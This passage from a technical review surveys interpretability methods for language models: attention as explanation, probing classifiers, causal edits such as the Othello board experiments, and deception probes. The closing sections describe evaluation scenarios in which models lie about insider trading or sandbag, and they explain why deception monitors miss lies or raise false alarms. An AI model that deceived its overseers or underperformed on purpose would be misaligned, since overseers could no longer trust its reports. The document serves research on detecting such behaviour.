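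Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed how attention maps can mislead an auditor. They trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The classifiers still used these words, but they no longer stood out on the attention maps, and people who saw the maps wrongly believed the classifiers were unbiased.

### From one attention layer to many heads

A transformer language model has no single set of attention weights to shuffle, and its MLPs and residual stream also affect the output. The mixing of context that Serrano and Smith examined should be a bigger problem in deep transformers, as Abnar and Zuidema's results for raw attention weights in middle layers suggest. The 2019 tests are also hard to apply to language models. Serrano and Smith noted that a flipped decision is informative when a classifier has five options, but that almost any change might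 alter a language model's next word.

Attention averaged over heads can be misleading. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word, for example "Paris" for the capital of France. The model used the forbidden word anyway on 624 of 2,500 prompts. On average across heads, it attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not" in 90% of these failures, but also in 93% of the successes. This pattern therefore doesn't distinguish failures from successes, and it doesn't show that the model failed because naming the word drew attention to it. The first version of the paper had not reported how common such patterns were among successes. A single head might still behave differently in the two cases.

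*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. Of five texts inserted as interventions, the one that received the most attention did not change the model's behaviour, and the only one that changed it ranked third for attention.

Individual heads can be more informative than their average. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, estimate how much each part of a prompt influenced a generated answer by giving every head its own coefficient:

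score(s) = Σ_{l,h} θ_{lh} A_{lh}(s)

Here A_{lh}(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to part s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The method learns the coefficients θ by deleting random parts of many prompts and measuring how the probability of the original answer changes. Scoring a new prompt then requires no deletions. The scores were about as accurate as those of methods that make many deletions for every prompt, even where averaging all the heads was quite inaccurate.

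In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the lengths of field goals in an American football report. One head attends to the three relevant numbers, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated text. Attention weights therefore contain information about which parts of a prompt matter, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed deletions to learn which heads' weights are informative. A large coefficient doesn't prove that a head transmits the information, since the head may only attend to the same words as the heads that do.

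### Changing attention in language models

A more direct test is to change the attention weights inside a language model and see whether its behaviour changes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this with function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They suspected that these tokens relay information along a sentence, so they added a constant to the attention scores for these tokens in every head and layer. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's weight by e² ≈ 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights. After rescaling, average attention to function words was 16–24% higher.

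Predictions from GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve significantly, and those from Llama-3.2-3B got worse. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The experiments confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the increase may have been smaller at the distances that showed no benefit. The Llama results come from two random seeds, and the largest model has 3.2 billion parameters. Adding the same constant in every head could also help in some heads and do harm in others.

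In a separate retrieval experiment, which did not alter attention, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Attention declines faster with distance in the Llama model, so this comparison points against Dangal and Shakya's conclusion that a faster decline doesn't mean worse retrieval.

Increasing attention to instructions has worked better. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three ways to do it:

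- PASTA reduces attention to everything else in selected heads.
- SpotLight adjusts all heads so that the instruction gets at least a target share of attention.
- InstaBoost adds a fixed amount to the instruction's scores in all heads.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), which introduced SpotLight, reports that the method consistently improved instruction following on four tasks, in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes a method that edits the inputs to the attention mechanism instead, and that also improves results when a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

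*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that a token's contribution to a prediction depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, which would explain why steering attention works for instructions and not for function words. More attention to an instruction adds information relevant to the task, while more attention to a comma may add little that is useful. Even where steering works, it shows that changing attention *can* change behaviour, not that a model's ordinary weights explain a particular answer.

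Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, come much closer to showing that. They gave models four-option multiple-choice questions, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly after the neutral sentence but got wrong after the passage by choosing the answer it argued for. In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the switch to the wrong answer.

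Sun and colleagues then ran the model on the persuasive prompt, but replaced this head's attention weights with those it had computed on the neutral prompt, leaving its value vectors unchanged. The probability of the correct option rose by 42.1 percentage points on average. Replacing the head's entire output raised it by 47.3 points, so the weights alone accounted for nearly 90% of the head's effect.

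They also found that the head's value-output pair copies the identity of the option it attends to almost unchanged, so attending to an option pushes the model towards choosing it. When they added a direction to the head's keys to draw its attention to a particular option, the model selected that option more often, but adding the same direction to the values had a negligible effect. They found the same mechanism in Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Small trained corrections to the keys of such heads raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points, while preserving at least 95% of the models' decisions on neutral ones. They tested only multiple-choice tasks and leave open whether persuasion works this way when a model writes freely.

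This experiment avoids much of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to arbitrary weights, because the model itself had computed the substituted weights on a matching prompt. (Combining them with value vectors from the other prompt is still artificial.)

### What each side means by "explanation"

Jain and Wallace hold that an explanation should identify the words responsible for a prediction, and that a very different set of weights should not give the same prediction. By this standard, attention weights do not explain many of their BiLSTM predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries strengthen that conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the adversaries should make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in the attention weights more cautious.

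An explanation can also be a partial description of what happened inside the model. Attention weights provide one by construction, since they are the proportions in which a head or layer combined its value vectors. This description is true even if other weights would have produced the same result, so Wiegreffe and Pinter are right in this sense. However, it covers only one step and leaves out what the vectors contained.

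They are also right if an explanation only has to be plausible, because one prediction can have several plausible explanations. Bibal and colleagues cite a study in which attention weights agreed fairly well with the words that people highlighted. But Pruthi and colleagues' gender-biased classifiers show why an auditor needs more than a plausible explanation.

For transformers, a causal sense of "explain" is more useful. A head's weights explain an answer to the extent that changing only those weights changes the answer. The head that Sun and colleagues found in Llama-3 meets this standard on their multiple-choice questions, though an attention map alone could not have shown this.

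## Probing: what can be read from activations, and whether the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It can find information that attention weights don't show, but the model may not use that information. Much of the argument over probing comes from assuming that a model uses whatever its activations encode.

### Building a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether GPT-2 small's residual stream at the final "to" of the Mary and John sentence contains the name that occurs twice. They would:

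1. Write many sentences of this type with different names, and label each with its repeated name.
2. Run the model on every sentence and save the stream vector at "to" after a chosen layer. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
3. Train the probe on part of the data to predict the label from the saved vector.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining sentences, then repeat the procedure for other layers.

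A linear probe is the most common kind. It multiplies the activation h by a matrix with one row per label, adds a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | h) = softmax(W h + b)

Training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled examples:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The loss is low when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. An MLP probe adds one or more layers of neurons before the softmax, so it can also detect properties that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can't.

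For a yes-or-no property there is a probe that needs no iterative training. The difference-of-means probe averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

u = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

score(h) = u · h

A text counts as positive if its score is above a threshold. Researchers also use u as a steering vector, adding a multiple of it to the activations to change the model's behaviour, as Barez and colleagues describe. The two kinds of probe can give different directions for the same property, because a linear probe also learns to discount variation that both groups share.

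### Syntax trees as distances

Some properties are relations between words rather than labels on single words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" and "was" are adjacent, but it is the chef who was out of food. A dependency tree represents this by linking each word to the word it depends on. "Chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away, as *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains.

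Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's vectors contain whole trees of this kind. They looked for a single matrix B that makes the squared distance between any two words' vectors match the number of links between the words:

min over B of Σ_sentences (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

Here n is the sentence's length and d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j in a human-annotated tree. To turn the predicted distances back into a tree, they took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They also trained a second matrix to make ‖Bh_i‖² match word i's depth in the tree, and used it to recover which of two linked words depends on the other.

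| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

ELMo is a recurrent language model from 2018. The probe did much worse on the untrained network, so it couldn't build good trees from just any informative vectors. It also needed few dimensions, since mapping BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions to more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

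Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep network would parse more accurately than their structural probe from the same vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that even a simple parser with as many parameters as the probe recovered trees better in seven of nine languages. The structural probe is still useful because it tests a specific claim about geometry, that one measure of distance fits every pair of words in every sentence.

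*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this protocol, training one 64-dimensional probe per layer. But in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that the average score hides a bias in probes of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Overall, their probes did far better than the raw activations, and the predictability of the words made little difference. However, accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points once the two were three words apart. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse".

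One likely cause is the training data, in which most linked words are next to each other. Diego-Simón and colleagues also mention that the models may represent the syntax imperfectly, or in a way that no linear map can recover. It is therefore hard to tell whether a probe's errors and successes come from the model or from the probe itself.

### Two reasons to doubt a high accuracy

A probe may detect a property that is only correlated with the labelled one. In every sentence of the Mary and John type, the repeated name is also the subject of the last clause, so a probe with perfect accuracy might be detecting either property. Testing it on sentences where the subject is not a repeated name, such as one in which a third person gives the drink, would help show which property it detects.

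The other reason is that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could identify each word, memorise its usual part of speech, and score well even if the model represented nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 real ones at their natural frequencies. If "the" happens to draw "verb", it counts as a verb wherever it occurs. No linguistic knowledge helps with this, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first layer:

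| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 20 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the MLP to 10 neurons barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably widen the gap between real and random accuracy.

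The two probes also made different errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP was combining two clues, the plural ending and the word's place in a name, to make a distinction of its own.

But simple probes may miss some information about syntax. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends, an MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) only 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7, meaning that it did slightly better on the random version of the task, so its higher accuracy can't establish that the activations contain syntactic information the bilinear probe missed.

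Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

A control task of this kind detects only one shortcut, and would not reveal that a probe for the repeated name was detecting the subject instead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on a random task. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, but other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption, which is doubtful because a probe has to recognise a word before it can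 look up the word's random tag, and some activations make this easier than others.

### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) evaluate probes by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, instead of by accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. If both have the same probe, Alice can send label yᵢ using −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits, so the total cross-entropy loss in bits is the length of her message. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, and a complicated probe takes more bits to communicate.

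One way to count this cost, called the variational code, is to transmit the probe's parameters explicitly, spending fewer bits on those that don't need to be precise. The other, the online code, never transmits them:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
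3. Alice uses this probe to send the next block, which roughly doubles the data, and they repeat from step 2 until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i+1 | its activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and θᵢ are the parameters learned from the first i blocks. A probe that needs few examples gives a short message.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using an MLP probe with two layers of 1,000 neurons. The lengths below are for the variational code, and the online code gave similar results.

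| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Message length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

In layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags, but the message was much longer. Training pruned unneeded neurons. In layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Description length is also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings for layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, whereas description length was always shorter for real tags.

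This is a better measure of how accessible a property is, and it avoids having to choose the right probe size by hand. It doesn't help with correlated properties, because an easy shortcut also produces a short message.

### Does BERT contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. If probing is meant to measure how much information activations R contain about a property T, the natural quantity is mutual information:

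I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy is never below it. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can find, and it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found the structure in the activations or learned the task itself.

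BERT computes its activations from the sentence, and processing can't add information, so the activations can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences produce different activations, the activations contain just as much, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The same would be true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing for linguistic properties may not be well founded.

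Their experiments therefore measured only how much BERT's vectors add to a vector that depends on the word alone. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, the estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) answered much of this objection in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. Mutual information measures what someone who knew the true probability distribution could extract. A real probe has limited data, and processing can make a property easier to learn from that data even though it adds no information in the strict sense. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore proposed measuring how much a learner can extract after N examples. With very few examples, BERT's high-dimensional vectors made the learner overfit and do worse than it did with no vectors at all. With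 plenty of English data, the contextual models helped, and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) helped most.

A related measure, V-information, limits the type of probe instead of the data:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in a chosen family V can achieve. If V contains only linear probes, the measure is the information that a linear probe could extract. Control tasks fit into this discussion as well. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compares them with Pimentel and colleagues' word-only baseline, and finds that the estimates are accurate when the probe fits the real and control versions about equally well.

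Accuracy doesn't measure an absolute amount of information, as Pimentel and colleagues argued, but researchers usually want to know how easily information can be extracted. Linear probes are a good way to measure this because heads and MLPs also begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can access whatever a linear probe can. They could still be reading different directions from the probe.

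### Information that the model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes only what its task requires. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data chosen so that a property such as verb tense did not help predict the answer. Probes could still decode the property well above chance. Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors, and nothing in training had forced the models to discard it.

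Unused information can persist even more easily in a language model, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream tends to stay there. A probe at layer 8 might succeed by detecting information that layer 2 added and layer 3 used, even if no later layer uses it.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and watch the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing, in a paper of the same name. For a yes-or-no property with probe direction w, the removal step subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

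h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often predict the property from another. The procedure trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes do no better than guessing.

Elazar and colleagues removed information about particular properties from BERT's activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word at a position where it could see that word. Its accuracy was normally 94%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced it to 62%, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it at 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin had no effect, although a probe could decode that property with 85% accuracy. Across the properties they tested, probe accuracy didn't predict how much removing a property affected BERT's predictions.

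If erasing a property leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, that doesn't show that the model ignores the property. Barez and colleagues point out that it may hold the same information elsewhere or have another way to reach the answer. If performance drops, the erasure may have damaged something else. For example, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase the type of each dependency link. Accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell, to 12%, when they removed 738 random dimensions.

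### Editing the board of an Othello model

A more informative experiment replaces a property encoded in the activations with a specific alternative and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with a small transformer trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, written as tokens such as "E3". The model never received a board or the rules, but after training on synthetic games, its top prediction was a legal move more than 99.9% of the time.

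In Othello, each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so deciding which moves are legal requires tracking the whole board. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong. MLP probes got 1.7% wrong on the trained model, but about 25% on a randomly initialised one.

They then tested whether the model used this board. They chose a disc, adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to the opposite colour, and continued the run. The model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the *altered* board by an average of 2.7 moves before the edit and about 0.1 after it. The edit worked equally well for boards that can't occur in a legal game, so the model can't simply have been recalling similar games from its training data.

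The linear probes' failure depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, noticed that the model plays both sides, so it is more useful to label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's than as black or white. A disc's label then changes with every move. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate, and adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits.

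Two conclusions follow. The model uses its internal board, which no probe accuracy could have shown alone. And a low accuracy doesn't show that a property is absent, since researchers may have described it in terms that don't match the model's own. (Othello makes this unusually easy to correct, because the rules say exactly what the right board and the legal moves are. There is no such standard for most of what a language model represents.)

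### Removing enough without removing too much

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*, give names to the two ways in which an edit can go wrong. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the representation of the target property. It is selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is a difference between two accuracies.) They combine the two scores in a harmonic mean:

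reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An intervention with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.1 has a reliability of only 0.18.

Every method tested traded off removing a property completely against leaving other properties intact. We would expect this under superposition. If the directions for "plural" and "subject" overlap, an intervention can't remove all trace of "plural" without also removing some of "subject". Nonlinear interventions were nearly always more reliable than linear ones, and more reliable interventions also had larger effects on the model's behaviour. So when a less reliable intervention has no effect, the model may still be using the property.

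Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, treat completeness as one of three assumptions behind causal claims from probing:

- The property is concentrated in the neurons or small subspace that researchers alter.
- The intervention removes everything that represents the property.
- The change in behaviour reflects the property itself.

They argue that papers should state these assumptions, and note that even Canby and colleagues don't formally declare theirs. The third assumption is the easiest to overlook. If a probe for the repeated name has instead found the direction for the subject of the last clause, editing along that direction could change the model's answer, and researchers would wrongly attribute the change to the repeated name.

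### When a probe's direction matters to the model

Sun and colleagues found that adding the same direction to a head's keys and to its values affected behaviour in one case and did almost nothing in the other. A causal test of a probe therefore applies to the layer, component and token position tested.

Barez and colleagues describe a test that needs two inputs, one with the property and one without. Researchers take the part of the first activation that lies in the probe's subspace and insert it into the second:

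h₂′ = h₂ − P h₂ + P h₁

where P is the projection onto that subspace. If the output for the second input shifts towards the property, the inserted part contains information that the model can use. Unlike removal, this tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. It has a pitfall of its own, because patching a subspace can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

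Probes can also be trained on the results of interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls applies Hewitt and Liang's idea to this shortcut by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, for which guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat the control for all 50 combinations of task and layer in the main analysis, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that moving an activation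 along the probe's direction would turn a failure into a success.

The table sets out how much each kind of result supports.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on new texts | One can decode the labels from these activations | Whether the probe detects the property or a correlate, and whether the model uses either |
| High accuracy with a good control or a short description | The information is easy to extract, and that shortcut doesn't explain it | Other correlates, and use |
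| Low accuracy | This probe failed with these labels | Whether the property is present in another form |
| Removal changes behaviour much more than random removal does | Something in the removed directions matters on these inputs | Whether it was the intended property |
| Removal changes nothing | The model can do without these directions here | Whether it has the information elsewhere |
| Editing the property to a new value produces the matching behaviour | The model can use this information at this location | How it computes the behaviour, and whether it normally does so this way |

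Some applications need only the first two rows. A monitor that flags dangerous requests has to detect them reliably, but it can do so with information that the model itself does not use. Its main weakness is that it may detect a correlated property instead of the intended one, and the two may stop occurring together on new kinds of text. Probes for lies and deception have this problem.

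## Probes for truth and deception

Detecting lies may be the hardest practical test of probing. When a language model outputs a statement that it represents internally as false, a probe on its activations might reveal this even if the text does not. Running the probe would also take little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. But training a probe requires examples of lies, and how researchers obtain them largely determines what the probe learns.

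### Where the labels come from

The oldest method uses statements that are plainly true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Researchers run them through the model and train a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. This training includes no examples of lying, but researchers aim to apply the probe later to the model's own assertions and flag any that it scores as false.

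Instructed pairs keep the statement fixed and vary the instruction. In an example from Bajwa and Poesio (2026), *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, one prompt tells the model that it is an honest AI assistant and the other that it is a deceptive one. In both, the user asks for a fact and the reply begins with the same scripted words, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The researchers cut the last five words of the original statement so that the reply could still end truthfully or falsely. They also keep the instruction, which contains the label, out of the probe's input. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the instruction, and the hope is that the difference reflects an intention to deceive.

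Researchers can also give a model a reason to lie and label its answers. This is closer to real deception, but someone has to decide which answers are lies.

A deception probe's score can depend heavily on whether the honest and deceptive test examples differ in the prompt or in the answer. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on instructed pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. On test examples where the answer was identical and only the system prompt made it deceptive, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. On role-playing scenarios where the prompt was identical and the answer itself was honest or deceptive, the best probe reached only 0.706.

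### Early truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on true and false statements. Burns and colleagues (2022) searched, without labels, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that difference-of-means probes could transfer between some factual topics.

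According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of statements from the probes' own training data. A probe for truth should reverse its answer when adding "not" makes a true statement false. Marks and Tegmark took the failure as a sign that such probes may have found something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

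### Strategic deception and false alarms

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, trained linear probes on instructed pairs in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on much more elaborate deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it an opportunity to lie. Another scenario tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation.

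*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. These are high scores for probes trained only on simple facts paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. But Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that later work found such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues didn't consider their probes robust enough to serve as a defence on their own.

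A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, especially if lies are rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a threshold that catches every lie and flags 1% of honest responses will produce about 100 false alarms for each lie. The six detectors tested in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) did worse. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each test set, none of them caught half of the lies in any of four models.

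### One deception probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better instruction pair would give a probe that works on every kind of deception. They wrote 23 pairs aimed at particular behaviours, of which 16 targeted types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Another 34 pairs varied the general wording. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets using Gemma 2 9B. The table gives AUROC for the default pair and for the deception-specific pair that worked best on each dataset.

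| Test data | Default pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen using separate validation examples, averaged 0.721, a gain of only 0.032. Matching a probe to each dataset gained 0.108. However, the matched probes were picked after the test scores were known, which would raise the average somewhat even if the probes differed only by chance.

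Two further checks suggest that chance isn't the whole explanation. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The probe for each type of deception also beat the default on newly generated test data for that type in 12 of 16 cases, though it ranked among the top three in only eight. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably.

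In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. The figure for the instruction pair in Llama 3.3 70B was similar, at 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect intent rather than content. But these percentages depend on how widely each factor varied, and the analysis covered only three layers.

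The models' activations contain the information that the transferred probes miss. Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports the same for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.706 on lies about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. When restricted to the right 15 or so of the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, it scored about 0.93 and 0.83, with its weights still trained only on role-play.

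Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples of the deception they wanted to detect to find those directions, and a monitor for new kinds of deception wouldn't have such examples. They therefore had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it was likely to generalise. This raised the insider trading score to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only to 0.662.

### What an instructed probe detects

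*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives reason to doubt that these probes detect lies. Kumar told Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer factual questions honestly in some cases and falsely in others, and trained probes on the last token of each answer. The probes scored at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples the model had given the right answer despite the instruction, and the probes flagged these as reliably as actual lies. They were detecting that the model had been instructed to deceive. That signal might reflect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or just a trace of the prompt.

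The probes also did worse when Kumar asked the models to answer in other styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion one. When Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four, the mean recovered to 0.979 and 0.983.

Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse. However, the 27-billion-parameter model's new probe also used a different layer. These are its mean scores on the four unseen styles:

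| Layer | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | One style | 0.485 |
| 34 | One style | 0.921 |
| 34 | Varied styles | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer. Varied training also helped, but its isolated effect is only the difference between 0.921 and 0.983.

Kumar also argues that no single direction represents deception, partly because a probe restricted to the direction of greatest variation scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, since ordinary linear probes also score each text along one direction, and they were nearly perfect. The poor transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence. In the largest model, the probe for false factual answers scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's other statements.

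### Probes that read backwards

An AUROC of 0.147 is far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.853, so the scores separate true from false examples fairly well but rank them in the wrong order. On its own, such a result from a truth probe doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu's paper, from September 2026, shows that the training labels can produce the same result. In a simple game, the system prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the other number. If the secret number is 1, the labels are:

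| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the task requires | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true number and the required answer are always the same there, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With rivals they are always opposite. Whatever the probe has learned, its scores on rival conversations must satisfy

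AUROC(true number) + AUROC(required answer) = 1

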